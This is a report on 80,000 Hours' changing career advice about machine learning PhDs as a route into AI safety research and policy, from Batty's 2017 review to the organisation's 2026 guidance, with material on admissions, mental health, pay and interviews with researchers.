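# The 80,000 Hours career review of the machine learning PhD as a route into AI safety

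## The 2017 review and its case for the PhD

On 19 June 2017, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review by Richard Batty. It recommended a PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced most of today's artificial intelligence, to people with a quantitative background who wanted their work to do good, above all by making AI safer or shaping AI policy. The review is still online, but 80,000 Hours now calls it outdated.

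Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011, when they were about to graduate and could find no careers advice that compared jobs by how much good they do. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. Donors cover the costs, so the advice is free. 80,000 Hours counts itself part of the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and shifted its strategy further towards AI in early 2025. In May 2026 it published a strategy that puts the dangers of advanced AI ahead of all other problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026).

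An 80,000 Hours career review describes one career path, gives a recommendation, and states how deeply staff looked into the path. Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular job or programme. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most work. A five-year degree looks very different to someone who expects this in eight years than to someone who expects it in fifty.

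Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on preventing AI systems from behaving dangerously. Research leads choose the questions, set direction and supervise others, while research contributors mainly carry out research that others direct, often as engineers. The two roles call for different training. In its 2023 *AI safety technical research career review*, 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor roles straight away, even without a background in machine learning. Batty's 2017 review did not distinguish between the two roles.

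### What the degree involves

Conventional software follows steps a programmer has written out. In machine learning, the programmer sets rules by which the software improves with experience, which helps with tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance. A doctoral student learns to design and build such systems. Batty's examples of research topics include a program that labels what is happening in a video and an analysis of how slang spreads online.

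In the US the PhD usually takes five or six years, with classes in the first two and research after that. In the UK it usually takes four years and consists of research alone, but British universities often want a master's degree first, so the difference in total time is smaller. In both countries students finish with a dissertation, which may be one long study or, more often in the US, a set of related papers. They spend their days programming, doing mathematics, reading papers and discussing ideas with collaborators.

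### The 2015 review

80,000 Hours had been considering doctorates before its 2017 review, and machine learning was not its first favourite. In June 2015 it published a post titled "Why an economics PhD might be the best graduate program" and another on whether to do a computer science PhD.

80,000 Hours' advice on AI goes back to December 2015, when it published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, the summary of a career review of what people then called AI risk research. Staff had talked to leading academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first groups to worry about risks from AI. They described the doctorate as "a natural next step" but said some people could skip it.

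The PhD also served in that review as a test of ability. Readers considering technical work were to ask whether they had a PhD or master's from a top-20 programme in computer science or mathematics, or could realistically do well in one, so a reader could pass the test without ever enrolling. Robert Wiblin (2017) kept the test in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, the organisation's profile of AI as a global problem, and said explicitly that the researcher should be capable of completing such a PhD but need not have that background.

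In 2015 the staff also found that some organisations, mainly those with strong academic ties, had more trouble finding researchers they wanted to hire than raising money. They called these groups "talent constrained" and warned that the situation was recent and could reverse. They deferred to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and to a few other sources about whether AI risk was worth a career, and offered no opinion of their own.

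80,000 Hours soon stopped deferring and launched its own profile of the problem, which *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced in April of that year. The announcement described work on the risks as mostly neglected, with total research funding well under $10 million a year. By the time Batty wrote about PhDs, AI was at the top of the organisation's list.

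### What Batty had to go on

The 2017 review draws mostly on conversations with people who had done or were doing machine learning PhDs. They included research scientists at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory in London), the co-founder of a robotics start-up, and students at top departments. Batty doesn't say how many people there were beyond "several". The other main source is an online guide to computer science PhDs by a professor at a leading department.

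80,000 Hours labelled the review "Based on a shallow investigation", which seems fair. Wiblin's problem profile had the next label up, "medium-depth", which for problem profiles meant interviewing at least five people with relevant expertise and examining one or more key uncertainties in depth.

Conversations of this kind are good evidence of what a PhD is like but much weaker evidence that it is worth doing, because research scientists at DeepMind and students at top departments are people for whom the route had worked, or was working so far. Batty also drew on an interview with two people who had dropped out, but both had quickly found good engineering jobs, which if anything counts against finishing. Batty has no figures on how many entrants end up in safety or policy work, or on what similar people achieve without the degree. Those figures would be the most useful to a reader, but the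 field was so small in 2017 that there may have been none to find.

### Learning an important technology

Batty gives five reasons for doing the PhD, beginning with the claim that machine learning is "perhaps the most important technology of the next decade". The support is decent. The review opens with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and footnotes document successes in image captioning, Atari games, helicopter flight and speech synthesis. As a sign of commercial demand Batty cites the prices that companies had paid for AI start-ups mainly to get the staff: a median of $2.5 million per employee. (The source quoted in the footnote has $2.4 million, across 11 deals.)

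The forecast has held up well, but it is an argument for learning machine learning, and a doctorate is one of several ways to do that. Batty adds that relatively few people had the skill but gives no figure, and elsewhere reports that about 700 students had signed up for MIT's introductory course.

### Shaping AI, the reason that carries the others

The next reason is the chance to work on "positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence", the organisation's phrase for reducing the risks of AI and steering it towards good ends. Batty says that this problem area scores highest in 80,000 Hours' ranking and needs more people with machine learning expertise. Batty concludes that working on it will be the best option for people who hold the degree, except those who have significant experience in another high-priority area or disagree with the ranking.

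As the second exemption shows, most of the advice depends on that ranking. Later, when helping readers choose between careers, Batty calls this PhD one of the best options for people who are suited to a PhD and agree that AI is among the highest priorities. A reader who puts global poverty first might do better with a doctorate in economics. Even the advice against other computer science PhDs depends partly on the importance of machine learning for the future of AI.

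Batty leaves the argument for the ranking to Wiblin's profile. Wiblin gave the problem 15 points out of 16 for scale, on an estimate that machine intelligence had a 1 to 10% chance of causing a serious catastrophe within a hundred years. It got 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, with about $10 million a year going into it, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, on the guess that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. The funding figure can be counted, but the other two are judgements Wiblin formed after talking to Bostrom, the Skype co-founder and donor Jaan Tallinn, and several researchers. Wiblin concedes that the organisation's staff "aren't the most qualified to judge" and names some people who disagree, including the economist Robin Hanson, who expects machines to overtake people too gradually for any one actor to gain decisive power.

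The profile's advice relied on Wiblin's estimate, based on surveys of computer scientists, that human-level AI had perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in 10 to 20 years. One survey went to the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, and 29 replied. On those odds, a student starting in 2017 would very probably graduate years before human-level AI arrived, so the length of the degree was more a personal drawback than a strategic one.

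Batty argues for the technical route into safety research in only a few sentences. Batty says that people with the skills for this research are in short supply and that a machine learning PhD "can be excellent preparation". Batty refers readers to another page for whether a PhD is necessary.

The claim that researchers were in short supply has reasonable support outside the review. The employers 80,000 Hours consulted in 2015 had reported the shortage. Wiblin also described a shortage of researchers, along with a surplus of funding. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on the problem and put spending at $9 million for 2017, up from $3 million in 2015.

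A shortage of researchers means that one more good researcher would be valuable, but it doesn't show that five years of doctoral study is the best way to produce one. Later in the review, Batty states that research positions in machine learning, in universities or in companies, require a PhD. Safety researchers mostly worked in those places, so the case for the PhD follows if the statement is true. Batty offers no source for it. In or after 2021, 80,000 Hours added to the reading list at the foot of the page an interview with Chris Olah, who worked at top AI laboratories without even an undergraduate degree. His exceptional career weakens "you'll need a PhD" to something more like "you will usually need one", though it does not refute the general rule.

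**Policy.** The case here is even shorter. After briefly describing policy work, Batty says that the degree provides technical background and credibility with other policy people, and links to a fuller guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017), published less than two weeks earlier. 80,000 Hours had promoted the guide with a podcast interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thanks Batty for comments on a draft.

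The guide supports the premise about technical background. Brundage calls it "an important and relatively rare asset" in policy work and finds the move from AI research into policy particularly exciting because so few people had made it. In the US, people with recent PhDs also had an established way to get policy experience through the science and technology fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which place scientists in government.

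Brundage also says that technical knowledge has to come with policy expertise, which a machine learning PhD does not teach. Ideally, according to the guide, a person would be familiar with many disciplines, including law, political science, economics, philosophy and security studies, and know at least one in depth. Brundage suggests reading roughly three AI papers a week until one can talk competently with researchers at a conference, even if one could not write a novel research paper, which is largely what a PhD trains people to do. Wiblin says that policy research almost never calls for top-end technical skills and that a doctorate "may be overkill in some cases", though it especially helps with science grantmaking.

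Batty partly agrees. The 2017 review suggests that an economics PhD may be the better choice for readers who have a background in economics, dislike programming, or are more interested in AI policy. Including the last group is odd, because the review's policy argument for the machine learning PhD is addressed to people mainly interested in AI policy. The two passages are consistent only if the machine learning PhD is for people who want to keep both technical research and policy open. Batty may well have meant this, but doesn't say so explicitly.

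### Other problems, pay and interesting work

The remaining reasons are largely for readers who do not end up working on AI risk. One is that machine learning can help with other social problems. Batty's main example is TREWScore, a system from Johns Hopkins University that flags hospital patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening does. Batty says this enables faster treatment, but the sentences quoted from the study show only earlier prediction, not whether more patients survived. Batty also briefly mentions forecasting dengue outbreaks, using satellite images to find the right villages for cash transfers, and predicting which plant proteins would make the best meat substitutes. Batty does not estimate how much good such work does or ask whether the people behind it needed doctorates, but warns that anyone attempting it must also learn about the problem itself.

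High pay is another part of the case. In June 2017 the salary site Paysa put median total pay for a machine learning engineer at $150,000, with a quarter earning $192,000 or more and a tenth at least $240,000. These figures also cover engineers with bachelor's and master's degrees. Batty expects people with PhDs to fall towards the top of the range, which is plausible, but the data cannot show what the PhD itself adds. There were two other signs of demand. One person in the industry reported demand from hedge funds, and Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that 80,000 Hours attended in 2015, had just opened its first specialist track, for AI companies.

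High pay matters in this way of thinking because it makes earning to give possible, which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate much of the income. Batty recommends this only as a temporary measure or a fallback, believing that using machine learning directly for good will probably achieve more than the donations would. Batty gives no calculation to support this, but it fits Wiblin's report that the field had more money than researchers.

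Batty's last argument for the PhD is that the work is intellectually demanding, done among some of the most able people on earth, and largely free of outside direction. This description rests on the interviews, which are the right kind of source for it. The freedom can also be a drawback, since Batty lists difficulty adapting to highly autonomous work among the reasons PhD students struggle.

At least some readers followed the advice as 80,000 Hours gave it. In *Career advice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computer science student in Germany who was about to finish a master's degree reported choosing a machine learning PhD, mainly after reading the organisation's articles. The student planned to work on technical AI safety, with earning to give as a backup. Having already decided on the PhD, the student did not want to take up a place in the one-to-one counselling.

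## The PhD compared with a job in industry, 2017 to 2018

Batty warned that a PhD can be hard on mental health, that it takes years, and that machine learning might become overcrowded. In the review, 80,000 Hours also told some readers to go into industry instead. In 2018 it interviewed a researcher who recommended the degree and two engineers who had quit their PhDs.

### Strain, time and competition

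Batty calls PhDs "notorious for being a psychological struggle" and blames isolation and the difficulty of working with so little direction. Batty supports this only with a quotation from a talk on Carnegie Mellon University's website that compares graduate school to a roller-coaster.

Better evidence has appeared since. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* pooled 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The estimate for anxiety, from nine studies, was 17%. Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so these averages are a poor guide to any one department. *Global prevalence and trend of anxiety among graduate students* (Chi, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) pooled 50 studies of graduate students in general and estimated the prevalence of anxiety at 34.8%, about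 twice the estimate for PhD students.

Surveys like these may also attract the students who are struggling most. Two Swedish teams avoided that problem by using health records. *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) found that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. Those rates are less than a third of the survey estimates. Part of the gap arises because records miss anyone who never seeks treatment. After the team adjusted for differences in method, its rates were still only 43% of the earlier rate for depression and 72% for anxiety.

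The records are most useful for identifying cause. Keloharju and colleagues found that PhD students fared worse than peers outside graduate school, and attributed all of the difference to time in the programme. Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, found that by the fifth year students' use of psychiatric medication was 40% above its level before the PhD. Use then fell, at about the time the average student finishes. The published version, *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (2025), reports that before they started, future PhD students had used such medication about as often as similar people with master's degrees. So Batty's warning was right, though the surveys probably exaggerate the scale of the problem. The Swedish studies cover doctoral students in all subjects, and machine learning students may do better or worse than the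 rest.

Another drawback is that a PhD takes four to six years, on relatively low pay. Batty adds that people who drop out lose most of its value, which makes it riskier than options that bring benefits sooner. That claim looks too strong, at least for the US. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) that American students could leave with a master's after about two years. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Leike also knew of students who were hired by top industry laboratories halfway through their PhDs.

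Batty's last worry was that too many people might enter machine learning, or that progress might disappoint and the number of jobs might shrink. In 2017 many departments already had record numbers of applicants, and Batty expected entry requirements to rise. In March 2018 Leike called applications "extremely competitive", partly because so many senior people had left universities that few professors remained to train students. But he did not think anyone who did well in the degree would be short of options.

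### Batty's rule and the cost of five years

According to the review, research positions require a PhD, but a master's is enough for most other industry jobs, even at firms such as Google, and going on to a PhD "probably isn't worth the time cost". The degree can help founders whose start-ups develop cutting-edge techniques. Batty suggests that people who don't want to be researchers, or who have little chance of succeeding in academia or at a top company, consider data science, software engineering, quantitative trading or founding a technology company.

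If the doctorate is no advantage outside research, the review's argument that high salaries favour the PhD is weaker. For most people, high pay would then be a reason to learn machine learning and perhaps stop at a master's.

Batty doesn't estimate how much income a student gives up by doing the PhD. This report's rough estimate uses the review's pay figures for machine learning engineers and assumes that the student receives a stipend of $30,000 a year and pays no tuition. Over five years, the student would receive $150,000. An engineer at the 25th percentile, on $117,000 a year, would earn $585,000, and one at the median, on $150,000 a year, would earn $750,000.

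| Length of PhD | Pay given up, 25th percentile | Pay given up, median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $348,000 | $480,000 |
| 5 years | $435,000 | $600,000 |
| 6 years | $522,000 | $720,000 |

These sums are before tax and ignore raises. The salary figures also mix levels of seniority, so the median engineer had probably been working for some years. A new graduate would be closer to the 25th percentile, or below it, but could expect raises over the five years. Paid internships, which Batty recommends during the PhD, would narrow the gap.

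Suppose the doctorate raised someone's salary from the median to the 75th percentile, $192,000, a gain of $42,000 a year. Recovering $600,000 would then take just over 14 years, assuming the engineer who skipped the PhD never got a raise. The degree looks like a poor financial investment, which agrees with Batty's rule.

The money matters less for someone who wants to work on AI safety. Leike agreed with Wiblin that researchers were scarcer than money, which would make the donations an engineer could have made a minor loss. The greater loss is the work the person could have done in those five years, which may be a lot for a strong programmer and very little for someone who hasn't yet learned how to do research.

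### Getting in and choosing a programme

According to Batty's interviewees and the online guides, admission depends almost entirely on showing that you can do good research. Undergraduates should work with an academic at their university or find a summer research position. Those taking a master's should choose one that includes a lot of research and preferably lasts two years. Ideally, applicants have one or two publications before they finish their degree. Otherwise, they should have a completed paper, even if it is unpublished, which Batty thinks is worth delaying graduation for.

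Letters of recommendation come next, ideally from active researchers whom the admissions committee knows and who can discuss more than the applicant's performance in class. Applicants also need a personal statement about their research and, unless they plan to do pure theory, evidence that they can program. Grades count for much less. Batty suggests that American applicants aim for a grade-point average of about 3.6, above which more research experience helps more than better marks, and that British applicants aim for a first or high upper second. The target was about 165 on the quantitative section of the GRE, the standardised test that American graduate schools used. Batty describes all of these as rough aims. The minimum mathematics is probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra.

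Since people can't easily tell whether research suits them until they try it, Batty lists ways to find out, from the quickest to the slowest:

1. Talk to a few machine learning PhD students.
2. Take an online course or a university class.
3. Enter online competitions.
4. Work through more courses and textbooks.
5. Read research papers and try to replicate their results.
6. Do a summer research internship.
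7. Do a master's degree that includes research projects.

The order is sensible because most people who will dislike the subject will find out before they have spent much time on it. But the steps don't all test the same thing. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had told 80,000 Hours that people could judge their fit for research by quickly implementing models from recent papers. Leike said this was the one point on which he would have answered differently. At DeepMind, research engineers specialised in implementation, which freed researchers to think about larger questions. Leike thought better signs of a researcher were getting obsessed with puzzles, thinking about unanswered questions in their spare time, and explaining new ideas clearly to people who don't yet understand them. On this view, someone could enjoy the fifth step and still be better suited to engineering. A research project with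 a supervisor, which Leike recommended, tests fit for research more directly.

Batty advises students to join a group that regularly gets papers into the top machine learning conferences, and considers the group's reputation much more important than the university's. The choice of adviser matters just as much as the group. The adviser should be supportive and share the student's interests, and applicants should ask current students whether they are happy. Fame is secondary, because famous researchers have money and connections but are often too busy to comment on a student's work. Leike gave the same advice. Batty also tells applicants to check that funding is guaranteed and that the adviser isn't about to move, which can be "catastrophic" if nobody else has the right expertise. Applicants should also consider the teaching load, the atmosphere in the laboratory and whether they would be happy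 living there. People interested in AI safety should look for a university with a group already working on it.

Batty's two favourite topics are deep learning, which uses networks loosely modelled on the brain, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Reinforcement learning might be easier to get into because deep learning was attracting so much attention. A student could also combine the two. The application, such as vision or speech, matters less as long as the student learns the underlying methods. Batty suggests picking one where progress is under way but hasn't levelled off.

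### Jan Leike's case for the PhD

Leike had taken the route that Batty recommends. After a master's in Germany, he did a machine learning PhD at the Australian National University, spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, and joined DeepMind. He called starting the PhD when he did "a very good decision".

He recommended it to others mainly because DeepMind's safety team could not find enough people who were excited about safety and had a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience. Researchers usually needed a PhD, though he mentioned exceptions such as the Google Brain Residency, a training programme that gave similar experience. Research engineers did not strictly need one if they were very good at coding and understood machine learning.

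Leike knew whom his team was struggling to hire, so this is much better evidence of a shortage than anything in Batty's review. But it is one team's experience at one moment, and a student who started a PhD that autumn would not apply for jobs until about 2022 or 2023. The shortage was also of people with both machine learning expertise and an interest in safety, so DeepMind could have eased it by getting machine learning PhDs interested in safety, without anyone starting a new degree.

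Leike described the PhD as a package of related skills and did not value the certificate for its own sake. He said online courses and free papers could teach a great deal of machine learning but "don't really teach you research skills". People who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. He also thought many people rushed into safety before they had learned enough. He advised people to switch to safety once they felt confident in their skills, perhaps late in the PhD or after it.

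### Two engineers who left their PhDs

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, November 2018) presented a faster route into AI safety than the PhD. Its guests were Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, and Catherine Olsson, who had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups.

Ziegler had got into Stanford's PhD programme with almost no background in machine learning. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data. His admission fits Batty's view that admissions committees care most about research ability. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research agenda of his own, and a genetic test had given him a medical scare that turned out to be a false alarm.

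After a couple of months of small projects, Ziegler decided to apply for engineering jobs. Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, sent him a list of key papers in deep reinforcement learning. According to Olsson's companion guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Ziegler and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks reading 20 to 30 of the papers and writing their own versions of a handful of the main algorithms. They spent two to ten days on each, starting with very easy tasks and moving up to Atari games. Ziegler then got offers from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

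Olsson's route was slower. She spent three years on a computational neuroscience PhD at New York University, found the work solitary and slow, and left with a master's. She wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly, while the company was looking for software engineers. OpenAI hired her after a trial project.

According to Olsson's guide, such jobs require a technical bachelor's degree or comparable experience, plus enough programming skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. Some safety teams required no machine learning. For the others, she expected newcomers to need at least 200 hours (five 40-hour weeks) of focused practice in implementing and debugging algorithms. In the interview, she guessed that most software developers could make the move if they had the time and money to retrain.

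Two successes can't show whether she was right, because estimating the odds also requires knowing how many people tried. 80,000 Hours invited Olsson and Ziegler because the shortcut had worked for them. During the interview, Wiblin raised the problem of sampling only "from the top", and Ziegler said he didn't think many people had attempted anything like his six weeks. The only failures he described were a few good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too painful.

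The pair also had unusual advantages before they started. Both had studied at MIT and won places on PhD programmes. Ziegler could contact the head of the team he wanted to join directly, and could afford months without a job. Olsson said that luck played a large part, and that OpenAI would not have been hiring rapidly if she had left in a different year. The interview is good evidence that some safety jobs did not require a PhD in 2018, but poor evidence of an ordinary programmer's chances of getting one.

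Ziegler's experience is consistent with Leike's view that engineers could manage without the degree, since Ziegler mostly implemented ideas from OpenAI's research scientists. He estimated that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. The rest was following the literature closely and deciding what to try next, which he hoped to do more of. Ziegler and Olsson both thought they were learning more at work than they would have in a PhD. Olsson still recommended the degree to people who need several years with a mentor whose research judgement is very sharp, and Ziegler thought it made sense for people who already have their own questions and believe that a university is the best place to pursue them.

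80,000 Hours later edited Batty's review to link to the interview, which came out more than a year after the review. Right after the review's warning about dropping out, 80,000 Hours now tells readers that they may be able to skip the PhD and get a less senior industry job within a year.

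## How 80,000 Hours changed its advice, 2021 to 2026

Three years after Olsson and Ziegler described their shortcut, 80,000 Hours still treated the PhD as the normal way into AI safety research. Its review of that career, in a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum dated November 2021, said "the first step" was usually a machine learning PhD at a good school. The copy links to later material, so some of the wording may be more recent.

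80,000 Hours argued for the PhD mainly because universities and DeepMind offered a large share of the best positions and were likely to require the degree for research roles. It also liked that someone who gave up on safety research could still use the PhD to work in AI policy or applied AI, or to earn to give.

People who preferred engineering could take a master's or train in industry. 80,000 Hours already distinguished researchers, who directed the programme, from engineers, who built the systems and ran the analysis. But it presented engineering as a good alternative for people who didn't want to be research scientists, and the eventual aim of the path was to become a research lead. A reader with no strong preference would probably have decided to do a PhD.

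One reader commented under the copy that several people thought this was becoming less true. The reader cited a later 80,000 Hours interview with Leike, who had recommended the degree in 2018. The reader also suggested saying more about other options and about the drawbacks of a PhD if AI may arrive soon.

### Research leads and contributors

In July 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new review of the same career, *AI safety technical research*. It makes the choice depend on whether the reader wants to be a research lead or a research contributor.

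The PhD is still "practically the default" for research leads. 80,000 Hours thinks its main benefit is practice at setting and pursuing a research agenda, which is a large part of a lead's job. Contributors to experimental research can often get the career capital they need faster by working as software or machine learning engineers. Some later become leads without a PhD, and at some large laboratories the two roles are becoming less distinct.

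80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of leads have PhDs, but gives no figure. This is weaker evidence for doing a PhD than it sounds. People who were leading teams in 2023 had mostly trained when the field offered fewer other ways in, and people who can get into a top doctoral programme might have become leads without it. 80,000 Hours partly allows for this second point when it says that being the sort of person who could get a PhD helps to show fit for the work, much as having one does.

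The evidence for the engineering route comes from employers, who described tests that a good engineer could pass without enrolling in a degree program. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview people who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic

 looked for the ability to write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work.

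However, 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. In 2017, it had reported a shortage of researchers. If the field now lacks people to supervise newcomers, it needs more research leads, the role for which 80,000 Hours still favours the PhD.

Universities practically require a PhD for theoretical research, which is closer to mathematics than to programming. In industry, many theorists have a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but employers don't always insist on it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad mathematical knowledge and a lot of prior thought about alignment. There are few such jobs, so this exception won't help many people.

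### Four things to weigh

80,000 Hours asks readers considering a PhD to think about their long-term aim, the research topic, the mentorship on offer and the work environment.

The long-term choice is between leading and contributing. Readers who don't know which they want should try a project or an internship in each, or work as a research assistant before committing to a degree. Students also risk getting tied to a topic they don't believe in. A topic that seems useful for AI safety is better for the student's career, other things being equal, and the research may do some good in itself.

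Some people would learn much more from a manager in industry than from the PhD supervisor available to them, and for others the reverse is true. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a supervisor's current and former students frank questions, as Batty had. The work environment also matters, because doctoral students spend long periods alone with very little feedback, which some people enjoy and others find extremely difficult.

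Much of this depends on the particular position. Readers can decide in advance whether to aim for a lead role, but they can't compare supervisors and topics until they have offers. It therefore makes more sense to apply for jobs and PhDs at the same time than to choose between them before applying.

### A higher bar for admission

Entry requirements rose, as Batty had expected. In 2017 the advice was to have one or two publications if possible, and at least a completed paper. By 2023, 80,000 Hours thought getting into a top-20 programme would probably take something like two papers, one as first author at a workshop and one as third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and workshops are smaller meetings attached to conferences. Applicants would also need references, probably from machine learning academics,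 and "a fair bit of luck".

80,000 Hours cites no admissions data for this standard. But Adam Gleave, whose guide to getting a PhD the review recommends, was one of its three outside readers, so the estimate probably received some informed scrutiny.

Publishing the papers takes time. Most machine learning master's degrees prepare students for industry, so applicants need a research-focused one or, better, an internship in a research group. AI safety internships can be a worse choice at this stage, because publishing may be harder and mentorship more limited. Some applicants will need a year or two as a research assistant, and those jobs are competitive too.

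One to two years as a research assistant followed by a PhD of four to six years takes five to eight years in total. Someone who began as a research assistant in autumn 2023 would finish between 2028 and 2031. An applicant with two such papers may also be close to passing DeepMind's test for engineers, so many of the people best placed to start a PhD could instead apply for contributor jobs straight away.

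### Two reversals

Batty had written that anyone who wanted a machine learning research position, in a university or a company, would need a PhD. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that some technical research roles will require one "but many won't".

Part of this change comes from a broader definition of research. Batty treated engineering as an industry job outside research, for which a master's was enough. The 2023 review counts many engineers as research contributors. If Ziegler was an engineer at OpenAI, his job was consistent with Batty's rule, but under the newer definition it is a clear example of a research role without a PhD. The advice also changed in substance, because 80,000 Hours now says that contributors can rise to lead research.

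It is unclear how often employers require the degree. In its advice on testing one's fit, 80,000 Hours says that "many (but definitely not all)" safety research roles will require a PhD, which is much less encouraging than its passage on whether to do one. The two statements can both be true if the field has plenty of jobs that require a PhD and plenty that do not, but 80,000 Hours gives no count of either.

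80,000 Hours also reversed its position on dropping out. In 2017 it warned that students who left early would lose most of the PhD's value. In 2023 it argued in the PhD's favour that students could drop out fairly easily if they learned that AI timelines were shorter than expected. This was part of an argument that timelines should matter little in deciding whether to do a PhD, mainly because personal fit matters more and a PhD can include useful work.

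The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since leaving can be easy and still set a student back considerably, but they rest on different views of what a student has gained after two years. If those years produced useful safety research and taught as much as a first job would have, the student keeps most of the benefit after leaving. That is plausible with a good supervisor and a relevant topic. A student with neither is still in roughly the position Batty described.

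### Policy careers

80,000 Hours first became keener on the machine learning degree as preparation for policy work, then much less so. Batty had called the PhD good preparation because it gave people technical knowledge and credibility. In 2021, 80,000 Hours' review of policy careers, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, recommended machine learning above all other graduate subjects for readers who could get into a top-10 computer science school. For other readers, it suggested law at Yale or Harvard, or international relations if they were more interested in research.

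A version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* that quotes a July 2023 speech no longer gives machine learning that priority. It says the career especially suits Americans who can get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning, and doesn't rank the four.

80,000 Hours gives its current advice in *Technical governance* (2026), a review of policy jobs that need technical knowledge. It says an advanced technical degree is helpful or necessary for some of these jobs, but people can do many of them without one. Employers in Washington often highly value a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, even when the people who hold these degrees consider them modest credentials. Explaining technical ideas clearly to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier.

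One of its examples shows what knowledge the work requires. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Spotting that loophole in advance would have required understanding hardware and how companies respond to rules, neither of which a machine learning PhD routinely teaches.

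80,000 Hours also suggests a quicker way to earn the credibility that Batty hoped the PhD would bring, by writing a single substantial and widely read analysis of a technical policy issue, which can establish someone as an expert. This is closer to Brundage's 2017 advice to learn enough to talk competently with researchers than to Batty's advice. The review is labelled an "in-depth investigation", and staff consulted several experts, but it has no figures on whom employers hired. It also says that a PhD may still be worth considering for someone who wants to do technical governance research, which takes many of the same skills as AI safety research.

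### The old page in 2026

The 2023 review links to Batty's page twice, describing it once as "more detailed (but less up-to-date)" and once as outdated by comparison. 80,000 Hours still had the page online in August 2026, with no such warning in its text for readers who arrived from a search engine.

Much of the older review is out of date. Its salaries are from June 2017, and its opening example is AlphaGo. Its ranking of places for internships puts DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory at the top, with Baidu, Twitter and IBM in the next tier. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is missing, but the 2023 review lists it as one of the top three companies for learning experimental safety research. Batty's advice on choosing a supervisor has lasted better, and much of it reappears in the newer review.

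80,000 Hours has also stopped featuring the career review prominently. In September 2026 the menu on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused career paths, including technical research, governance, security and grantmaking, but not the machine learning PhD. In June 2025 the 80,000 Hours archive still listed the degree as one of four careers for building career capital, alongside the economics PhD, working for a member of Congress and joining an early start-up. The newest item filed under "PhDs" was a podcast from March 2023.

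The newer review is also becoming outdated. It says that AI could plausibly transform society "by the end of the 2030s", the same words as in the copy that 80,000 Hours posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. Staff have since edited other parts of the page. For example, it now refers to Britain's AI Security Institute, a name the government adopted in February 2025. But the main advice on whether to do a PhD is the same as in 2023. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours repeated that the decision "doesn't depend (much)" on timelines.

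### Urgency and graduate school in 2026

Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours' advice has become more urgent. When it announced its shift towards AI in 2025, it suggested that others consider whether their work should produce results sooner. Benjamin Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours*, is a revised edition of the organisation's career guide with a large new section on AI.

Todd discussed the book on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. Some of the forecasters he most trusted had told him there was a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. He described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any job done on a computer follows by about 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

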